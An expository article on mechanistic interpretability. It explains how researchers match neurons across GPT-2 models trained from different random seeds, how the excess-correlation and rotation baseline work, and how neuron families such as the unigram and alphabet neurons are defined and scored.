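# Neuron families that recur across training seeds, and whether they are natural kinds

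## Neurons, random seeds and the idea of a neuron family

Some neurons in language models respond most strongly to one letter of the alphabet on its own, and more weakly to words and fragments that begin with that letter. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and found these "alphabet neurons". The copies had the same design and learned from the same text, but each began training from different random numbers. For 18 of the 26 letters, the first copy had an alphabet neuron with close counterparts in the others.

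Training only adjusts a model's weights to improve its prediction of the next piece of text, so there is no obvious reason why separate runs should each produce a neuron for the same letter. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations neural networks carry out, group such neurons into families. Neurons in a family respond to the same kind of input or have the same kind of effect on the output. Alphabet neurons are one family. Others contain neurons that track a word's position in the text, or that raise the probability that a year comes next.

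The same neurons recur across training seeds, which suggests that the families are part of how these models compute. But analysts looking through thousands of neurons may instead have grouped the ones that happened to fit a familiar label.

### What a neuron does inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and a common word often accounts for four of them, because "on" and "On" are different tokens and each has a second version with a space in front.

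GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network in which every token has a vector called the residual stream. In the medium-sized version this vector has 1,024 entries. It starts as a representation of the token and its position, and each of the 24 layers then adds to it twice. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone. The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, with 4,096 in each layer and 98,304 in the whole model.

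One neuron, number $j$ in its layer, computes

$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^j)$$

and adds $a_j \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$ to the residual stream. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the token's residual stream after rescaling. The dot product with the input weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j$ is large when the stream points in the direction that those weights pick out. The bias $b_{\text{in}}^j$ shifts the result, and a strongly negative bias keeps the neuron quiet unless the match is good. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ in these models is GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Large positive values pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. The resulting number, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation.

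After training, the output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$ are the same for every token, so a neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line, by an amount that varies. An analyst can therefore say what a neuron is either by the text that activates it or by what its output weights do to the rest of the model.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If one logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the odds of that token go up by a factor of about 2.7. The product $\mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$ gives the neuron's logit effect, the direct change its output weights would make to every token's logit.

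One more operation matters for what follows. Before a layer reads the residual stream, and again before the unembedding, the model applies layer normalisation:

$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $x_i$ is one entry of the vector, $m$ is the average of all its entries and $s^2$ is their variance. The operation subtracts the average from every entry and divides by the spread, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. Doubling every entry of the stream changes practically nothing in the result. What counts is how large each contribution is relative to the rest, so a neuron that adds a very long vector in one direction shrinks everything else in the stream after rescaling. (Real implementations also multiply and shift each entry by trained amounts, which Gurnee and colleagues absorb into the neighbouring weights.)

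### What a training seed changes

Before training starts, software fills the weight matrices with random numbers. The training seed is a number that determines these initial weights and, in some set-ups, the order of the training text. The text, tokeniser, architecture and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) stay the same from run to run.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) trained the GPT-2 copies, five small and five medium, for 400,000 steps each on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. CRFM described them only as models with different random seeds, so the runs may differ in the order of the text as well as in their starting weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing set of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. They report that they kept the data,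 code and training settings the same and varied the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the same documents are cut up differently in different runs.

Models that share a recipe in this way end up similar but not identical. Accuracy on standard tests hardly varied between the PolyPythias seeds, apart from two outlying runs, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the models' predicted probabilities. Runs first converged, then diverged, and only the larger models slowly converged again. Frequent tokens and function words converged faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. So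 when a neuron recurs across seeds, the overall similarity of the models is not enough to explain it.

There is also a more basic obstacle to comparing runs. Take neuron 945 in the last layer of one model. Neuron 945 in the last layer of another need have nothing to do with it, and this would be true even if the two models gave identical predictions on every text. The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the short proof for a layer without biases, and biases change nothing so long as each one moves with its neuron. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be a permutation matrix, one that shuffles the entries of a vector. Shuffle the input weights and biases with $\mathbf{P}$ and undo the shuffle in the output weights with its transpose:

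$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so shuffling before or after applying it gives the same result. The second works because shuffling and unshuffling cancel. A layer of 4,096 neurons has $4096!$ such orderings, a number about 13,000 digits long, and all of them compute the same function. Neither the usual random starting weights nor gradient-based training favours any of these orderings. As Bürgin and colleagues put it, the initialisation of an ordinary layer determines which neuron ends up with which feature. They study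 ways of removing this freedom, such as freezing some weights at the same values in every run, so that a given feature takes less weight to build in one neuron than in another. The GPT-2 models use none of these methods.

Neurons can be reordered in the same way in SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer used in many recent models, in which two sets of input weights feed each neuron. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applies this reordering. Finding a neuron's counterpart in another model therefore requires searching through that model's neurons and comparing how they behave on the same text.

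Shuffling the neurons of a layer can leave the network's function unchanged, but rotating them, which means replacing each neuron with a blend of several, generally does not, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If neurons could be rotated freely, searching for matching ones across seeds would be pointless. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, therefore describe the neurons as a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture distinguishes them from other directions in the layer. This makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron does, though the answer may not be simple.

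### Why a neuron with one meaning is surprising

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share.

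The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to represent more features than it has neurons. The features interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm if few of them occur at once. Olah and colleagues traced an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

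If superposition is common, few neurons should match between training runs. Suppose that in one run a neuron responds to a certain letter and also to medical abstracts. In the next run, the letter might share a neuron with football scores, or it might have no neuron of its own and exist only as a pattern across dozens. No neuron in the second run would then behave quite like the one in the first. Some theory supports this expectation. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) starts from mathematical results on when a network can recover the hidden variables behind its data. These results allow recovery only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, so almost every neuron would respond to a mixture of variables. The paper treats the existence of single-concept neurons as a contradiction and tries to explain it by the sparsity of the variables.

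The counts mostly support this pessimism. A universal neuron is one whose activations closely match those of some neuron in each of several separately trained models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first medium model qualify by the cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues chose. They take this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. They had also expected universal neurons to tend to be monosemantic, and by their own inspection these neurons usually had a clear interpretation. An alphabet neuron is therefore unusual both because training concentrated one feature in one neuron and because it did so again from different starting weights.

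### Where neuron families come from

The term "family" goes back to *Zoom In*, a paper on image models in the online journal Distill. Its glossary defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The standard example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which each respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation and together cover all orientations. Rotating an image that excites one curve detector gradually lowers that neuron's activation and raises the activation of the next. The curve family therefore has a testable internal order that doesn't depend on what the family is called. The alphabet family has no such order, because no gradual transformation turns an "f" into a "g".

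*Zoom In* also proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) Olah and colleagues labelled the hypothesis speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in several different image models, along with neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They also noted a problem with any comparison based on correlation: a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same images, even though they are different features. They suggested that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of visual features and look up each new model's neurons in it.

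The same researchers then sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1 into families, which they described as ad hoc collections of features that seemed similar. They suspected that some families were real, but said that many others were groupings of convenience or ones they had low confidence in. They had studied some neurons in great depth and others for a few minutes. In defence of the approach, they noted that Mendeleev arranged the elements, and naturalists arranged species, before anyone had a theory to justify the arrangement. They left open whether their own families reflected fundamental clusters or a somewhat arbitrary scheme that people find helpful.

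Gurnee and colleagues applied the word "family" to neurons in language models and used it more loosely. Their families can span many layers, and the members of some share an effect on the output, whereas the curve detectors shared a type of input. The same open question applies to these families.

### Recurring members and recurring families

Recurrence can mean two things. Member-level recurrence means that a particular neuron has a matching neuron in other training runs, as the alphabet neurons do. Family-level recurrence means that neurons of the same kind appear in other runs, whether or not they can be paired one to one. Gurnee and colleagues' clearest case of family-level recurrence comes from output weights. In all five medium models, neurons that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and neurons that lower such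 logits take over near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern by analysing each model's weights separately, without pairing neurons between models.

A family can recur across runs even if its members do not. If one run had neurons for "a", "e" and "t" and another had neurons for "b", "m" and "s", the alphabet family would recur although none of its members did. Conversely, the neuron for each of the 18 letters could reappear in every run even if "alphabet neuron" were only a convenient heading for 18 separate facts. Whether a family recurs also depends on how loosely it is defined. A family that included every neuron that lowers the logit of some token would probably recur in any language model. Research on members has gone further than research on families. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through the training of five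 small models, and they list as a limitation that they studied individual neurons rather than families.

A natural kind is a category that follows divisions in the world, rather than one drawn for convenience, and that supports predictions about members nobody has examined yet. Gold is a common example because the melting point of one sample holds for the next, whereas objects that weigh less than a kilogram have almost nothing else in common. To test whether the alphabet neurons are a natural kind, an analyst could check whether membership in the family predicts anything about a neuron in a new model besides the response to letters used to classify it, such as its layer, what its output weights do, or how removing it harms the model's predictions.

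## How neurons are matched across training seeds

To test whether a neuron recurs, an analyst runs the same inputs through two models, records every neuron's activations in both, and looks for pairs whose activations rise and fall together. The analyst must also choose which neurons to consider as possible matches and how close a match must be to count. These choices can change the number of neurons classed as "universal" by a factor of four or more.

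### Matching before GPT-2

The basic method comes from research on image models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. Each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. For every pair of units in the same layer of two networks, they computed the Pearson correlation of the units' activations over those images. Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores scale, so two units can match perfectly even if one's activations are ten times as large as the other's.

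Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. They first matched each unit with its most correlated unit in the other network, so several units could share a partner. They then required one-to-one pairs and chose the set with the highest total correlation. Most units with a good partner kept it under one-to-one matching, but some got a much worse one. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth must pair with something almost unrelated.

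In the first layer, the best correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some units had close counterparts while others seemed to exist in only one network. The matches did not depend much on the choice of score. When Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in that layer stayed the same.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to language in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained 18 models on English sentences, three to translate into each of five languages and three to reproduce the English. The models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and the layer studied had 500 neurons. MaxCorr scored a neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in any other model. MinCorr found the neuron's best match in each of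 the other models and used the lowest of those correlations, so a neuron ranked highly only if every other model had a good match for it.

They then tested whether translation depended on the shared neurons. In an English–Spanish model, setting the 50 top-ranked neurons to zero cut the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 cut it by only 2 or 3. The models differed in their training sentences and often in their target language, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a random seed. It still gave researchers a practical reason to look for shared neurons.

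Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, matched units across vision models that had learned different tasks. They compared an image generator with other vision models on 1,600 generated images, and accepted a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. This removes lopsided pairs, where one unit's closest match has many closer matches of its own. To find units common to all the models, they kept the generator units that had an accepted partner in every other model, even if those partners did not match one another.

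### Excess correlation, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed. At each of two sizes, they took the five models, labelled a to e, and used model a as the reference. They ran all five on 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other material. They left out padding, line breaks and the special token at the start of each sequence.

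The first step is to correlate every neuron in model a with every neuron in each of the other models. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not restrict the search to the same layer. For two medium models this means $98{,}304^2$ correlations, or about 9.7 billion. Storing the activations is not practical, because a single medium model would produce nearly 40 terabytes of them. But the correlation can be written in terms of sums. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the activations of two neurons at token $t$, and $n$ is the number of tokens, then

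$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

A program can therefore read the text in pieces, update the totals and throw the activations away.

The correlation is signed here, whereas Bau and colleagues used its absolute value. Flipping the sign of an LSTM neuron, along with the weights around it, leaves the model unchanged, so a strongly negative correlation can indicate a match. For example, a neuron that tracked verb tense in an English–Arabic model had a correlation of −0.69 with its best counterpart in an English–French model. GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently, so this argument doesn't apply to GPT-2.

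Next, for each neuron in model a, Gurnee and colleagues took its highest correlation with any neuron in model b, then did the same for model c and so on. This maximum will be above zero even for a neuron with no real counterpart, because there are 98,304 candidates and models trained on the same text carry much of the same information.

To measure this effect, they built a baseline by multiplying the activations of each layer in the other model by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which acts as an approximate rotation. Each of the 4,096 outputs is a random blend of all 4,096 neurons in the layer. The blends contain roughly the same information as the neurons, but no blend has special status. They then searched the blends for the best match, as before.

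The excess correlation is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the other models. Let $p_m$ be the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, and $q_m$ its highest correlation with any of that model's random blends. Then

$$\text{excess} = \frac{(p_b - q_b) + (p_c - q_c) + (p_d - q_d) + (p_e - q_e)}{4}$$

For an invented neuron, the calculation might look like this:

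| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match among neurons | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Best match among random blends | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one qualifies.

### How many neurons qualify

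In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) pass, though the January 2024 preprint gives 1.23%. The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues found the last figure surprising and suggested that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M and the small GPT-2 both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, yet the small GPT-2 has about 1,530 universal neurons, more than three times as many as Pythia-160M and also more than the medium model. The two small models differ in their training text and in how they represent a token's position. GPT-2's training also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step, while Pythia's did not. Any of these differences, or others, could contribute to the gap.

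The percentages also depend heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no cut-off is principled. Nandan and colleagues found that in small GPT-2 models three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons pass at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. (Their 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because they score each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four.) "Universal neuron" is therefore a label for one end of a continuous scale, and a statement such as "1% of neurons are universal" has no meaning without the cut-off.

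Averaging over models could also count a neuron as universal when it recurs in only some of them. Best-match correlations of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.30 average 0.795, so with a baseline of 0.23 the neuron would pass despite having no counterpart in one model. MinCorr would rank such a neuron low. These cases seem to be rare in practice, because among universal neurons in the medium model, the gap in correlation between the best-matching and worst-matching of the four models averages only 0.105.

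Depth provides a further check on whether matches are accidental. The search does not favour matches in the same layer, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match tends to be at a similar depth in the other model. Accidental matches would be more likely to be scattered across layers, although neurons at the same depth may also have similar activation patterns for more general reasons. If the tendency holds in larger models, analysts could compare only neighbouring layers, which would require much less computation.

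### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues compared each universal neuron with the other neurons in its layer, in all three models. Universal neurons usually have large weights. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a neuron with large weights has to improve the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. Universal neurons also tend to have a strongly negative input bias and are active on fewer tokens.

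Universal neurons differ most clearly from ordinary ones in the distribution of their pre-activations, the values that go into GELU. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from rare extreme values. Ordinary neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a bell curve, while universal neurons have very high values of both. A universal neuron's pre-activation is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that responds to a single uncommon feature. The distribution for a neuron that mixes many unrelated features would look more like a bell curve, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards that shape.

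Neurons at the other extreme are active on almost every token. Their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, most are in the first quarter of the network, and they have low excess correlations. Gurnee and colleagues list this pattern among the results they do not fully understand.

The profile is useful because it comes mostly from statistics not used in the matching. An analyst with only one model could use it to guess which neurons would recur in other runs, though Gurnee and colleagues do not report how accurate these guesses are. The profile also fits their view that universal neurons tend to have one meaning. But correlation is biased toward neurons with rare, large activations, so it may account for part of the profile.

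### What a high correlation can hide

Two neurons can be highly correlated even when their outputs are unrelated on 99.9% of tokens. Suppose a neuron outputs about 10 on one token in a thousand and small random values, with a standard deviation of 0.1, on the rest. Its counterpart in another model has the same large outputs on the same rare tokens, but its small values are unrelated to the first neuron's. The shared large values contribute about 0.1 to each neuron's variance and the small values contribute 0.01, so the correlation is about 0.1/0.11, or 0.91.

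That may be harmless if the small values have little effect on the model. It is a bigger problem if each neuron has a second meaning that the other lacks. If each also outputs 10 on one further token in ten thousand, but on different tokens in the two models, the correlation falls only to about 0.83, and the pair still passes easily. A high correlation therefore shows that two neurons share their most common strong response, but they may still differ in other ways.

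Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within the same model, and Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that some of these may respond to the same common features but to different sets of rare ones. Two such duplicates in model a can also share a best match in model b, so the 1,253 universal neurons do not amount to 1,253 distinct features.

Another weakness is that every comparison goes through model a, so a neuron's match in model b may not resemble its match in model c. Correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, and the angle between the neurons in b and c can be as large as the sum of the angles each makes with a's neuron. For the invented neuron above, the correlations of 0.82 and 0.78 correspond to angles of about 35 and 39 degrees. In the worst case, the neurons in b and c are 74 degrees apart, with a correlation of 0.28.

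The worst case is unlikely if a single feature explains the matches. If all three neurons respond to one feature and the rest of their activity is unrelated, the correlation between b and c is at least 0.82 × 0.78, or 0.64. The published score can't distinguish between these cases, but an analyst could by correlating the matches with each other or by repeating the search with each model in turn as the reference. *Rosetta Neurons* has the same gap, where every match goes through the image generator.

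### What the rotation baseline rules out

If a single neuron were no more meaningful than a random blend of neurons, the best blend would match about as well as the best neuron, and the excess would be close to zero. A high excess therefore means that the feature lies close to one neuron in the other model, not just somewhere in the layer. The baseline also accounts for the size of the search, because it uses as many blends as there are neurons.

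But even if individual neurons matter within a model, other training runs may not produce the same ones. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested these two claims separately in image models. They first took a trained network, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze the result and retrained the later layers, which could not undo the rotation. When they did this to one layer after another, accuracy fell about as far as if those layers had kept untrained random weights. Each network's accuracy therefore depended heavily on its particular neurons.

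Brown and colleagues then compared networks from different random starts, using the best one-to-one matching of neurons in each layer. The average match was far from perfect, and it barely improved when they made the network up to 32 times as wide. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Separate runs became more similar when they copied the first two blocks of one trained network into the next and froze them.

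These results are compatible with those for GPT-2. Brown and colleagues averaged over all neurons, and about 99% of the neurons in the medium GPT-2 model fail the test for universality, so a small minority can converge even if the layer as a whole does not. Unlike the comparison with untrained networks, however, the GPT-2 baseline uses rotated layers from trained models, so it can't show how many matches would exist before training.

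The baseline also does not fully account for accidental matches. A blend of thousands of neurons will usually have activations distributed close to a bell curve, so few blends have the rare, large activations typical of universal neurons. Two neurons with such activations might match each other by chance more easily than either would match a blend.

In a later study of larger models, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) controlled better for both problems. They accepted a pair of neurons if each was the other's best match, and found very few pairs in untrained networks. They also shuffled the token positions in one of two trained models, so that each neuron kept the same activations but these no longer lined up with the text. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. Chance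 and the distribution of activation values are therefore unlikely to explain most matches in their models, and probably don't explain most matches in GPT-2 either.

The rotation baseline may also cause analysts to miss some neurons that recur. If a neuron follows a broad signal that affects much of the layer, many random blends will pick up that signal too, which raises the baseline. A neuron with a match of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.5 has an excess of only 0.4, so it fails. A feature can also recur without its own neuron. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace, even though the individual units differed. Matching single neurons misses such features, which is one reason other researchers match sparse autoencoder features instead.

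### Larger models

The GPT-2 models have a few hundred million parameters at most. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine whether the share of universal neurons falls as models grow, because that would require larger models trained from several seeds.

Dravid and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They compared models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. At each size, they paired two models of similar size from different families. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the researchers cut the text only at boundaries that both tokenisers share and averaged each neuron's activations within the resulting pieces. They then counted the pairs of neurons that were each other's best match over about 10 million tokens.

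The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Larger models therefore have more matches, but the matches make up a smaller share of their neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the matched share is about a fifth as large. The exponent stayed in a similar range under a looser matching rule.

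They explain the pattern as a result of limited space. In their mathematical model, features compete for $N$ neurons, and the $r$-th most important feature has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. The isolation $s_r$ measures how far that feature dominates the neuron that represents it best. The network chooses the values of $s_r$ to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

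where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns: cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than further purifying a clean one. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and zero for all the rest. Substituting this into the budget shows that $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features isolated well enough to match across models. Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 would correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model does, however, assume that separately trained networks share the same ranking of features, which is a large part of what recurrence is supposed to establish.

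It also predicts that matched neurons will become more selective in larger models. This held in Pythia, where the output weights of matched neurons concentrated on fewer vocabulary tokens as the models grew, while those of other neurons did not. To test selectivity on new data, Dravid and colleagues chose two neurons in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that both seemed to respond to JavaScript, one with a match in OPT and one without. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The matched neuron scored 0.98 out of 1, while the unmatched one scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The difference is striking, but the test covered only two neurons.

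Dravid and colleagues' counts can't be compared with the 1.27% for GPT-2. Dravid and colleagues require a mutual best match but no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair can count as long as neither neuron has a better match. Their models also differ in training text, tokeniser and architecture, not only in starting weights. If large models from different families share a smaller proportion of their neurons, some of the decline may come from those differences, and two runs of the same large model might share more.

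The PolyPythia runs include ten seeds at each of five model sizes, so matching neurons could be counted directly across seeds. The largest models have 410 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 medium. The runs could therefore show whether GPT-2 small is an outlier, but not what happens at 7 or 30 billion parameters. Computation is also an obstacle at that scale, because comparing every neuron in one model with every neuron in another takes 4 trillion correlations if each model has 2 million neurons.

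## Neuron families defined by the text they respond to

A high excess correlation shows that a neuron has counterparts in other training runs, but not what it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inspected many of the neurons above the 0.5 cut-off by hand and grouped the ones they could interpret into families, which they call a partial taxonomy. Six of the families are defined by the text that activates their neurons: unigram, alphabet, previous-token, position, syntax and topic neurons.

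### Scoring a label

After the manual inspection, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, each for a yes/no property of a token. Some properties come from the vocabulary, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all in capitals. Others come from spaCy, a software package that marks each word's part of speech and grammatical role.

A label fits a neuron well if the neuron's activations differ sharply between "yes" tokens and "no" tokens and vary little within each group. The score measures this as a reduction in variance:

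$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of the neuron's activations, $y$ is 1 where the label is true and 0 where it is false, $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with a true label, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The numerator is the average variance within the two groups, and the denominator is the variance over all tokens. In the published version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues note that regression trees, which predict a number by repeatedly splitting data in two, use the same quantity to choose each split.

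Suppose a label applies to 1% of tokens. The neuron's activation averages 3 on those tokens, with a variance of 0.5, and 0 on all other tokens, with a variance of 0.02. The average variance within the groups is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.0248. The variance over all tokens also includes the gap between the two averages, which adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 3², or 0.0891, for a total of 0.1139. The score is 1 − 0.0248/0.1139, so the label accounts for about 78% of the variance.

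The score drops if the label is too broad or too narrow. If the analyst widens this label until it applies to 10% of tokens, only a tenth of which activate the neuron, the score falls to about 7%. If the label covers only half of the tokens that activate the neuron, the score is about 39%. An analyst who looked only at a neuron's strongest activations could easily miss either mistake.

Because the label has only two values, the score equals the square of the Pearson correlation between the label and the activations, so a score of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. The score therefore has the same weakness as the matching method. It depends mostly on large activations, so a neuron can score well even if the label leaves out some of its weaker responses.

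### Unigram and alphabet neurons

Unigram neurons are the most common type that Gurnee and colleagues found. Each one is active nearly every time the current token is a particular word or word fragment, and hardly ever otherwise. In GPT-2 medium, most of them are in the first two of the 24 layers.

Several neurons often respond to the same word but react differently to its versions, such as " on" and "On". Gurnee and colleagues also compared tokens that stand alone as a word, begin a longer word or come later in one, as "an" does in "an", "anagram" and "gigantism". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activation at " an" cannot depend on whether "agram" follows. The neuron can distinguish the word "an" from the start of "anagram" only to the extent that the earlier text makes one of them more likely.

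It is not obvious why a model needs unigram neurons. Each token already has its own embedding vector, and training can adjust every entry of it. A neuron that activates only on " on" adds a second, nearly fixed vector for that token, which training could have built into the embedding. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may not hold all the token-level information the model uses, and that unigram neurons provide an "extended" embedding with more capacity. One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each token's vector must both represent the token as input and score it as a prediction. The vectors that neurons add only have to represent the token as input. The Pythia models use separate matrices, so checking whether they have fewer unigram neurons would test this explanation.

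Universal neurons in early layers seem to matter. Nandan and colleagues zeroed the universal neurons in small GPT-2 models one layer at a time, and the predictions changed far more for the first layer than for any later layer. However, they did not separate unigram neurons from other universal neurons, and a change in the first layer affects the input to every later layer.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, had already found similar neurons without looking for recurrence at all. They studied OPT, a series of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, a nonlinearity that outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so every neuron is either on or off at each token. They used this to define a "token detector" in three steps:

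1. They kept neurons for which five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of the activations.
2. For each neuron, they kept only the tokens that switched it on at least 95% of the time they appeared.
3. They counted the neuron as a token detector if those remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors by this definition. Most respond to versions of one word. For example, one neuron detects "title" and "titles" with different capitalization and spacing, and another detects "he", "him" and "himself".

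The OPT detectors are spread over more of the network than the unigram neurons in GPT-2. In the largest model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below do not. Many other neurons in the first half of the network are "dead", meaning they never switched on in over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% are dead. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with shallow patterns such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to have a separate one for many of these patterns. Some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

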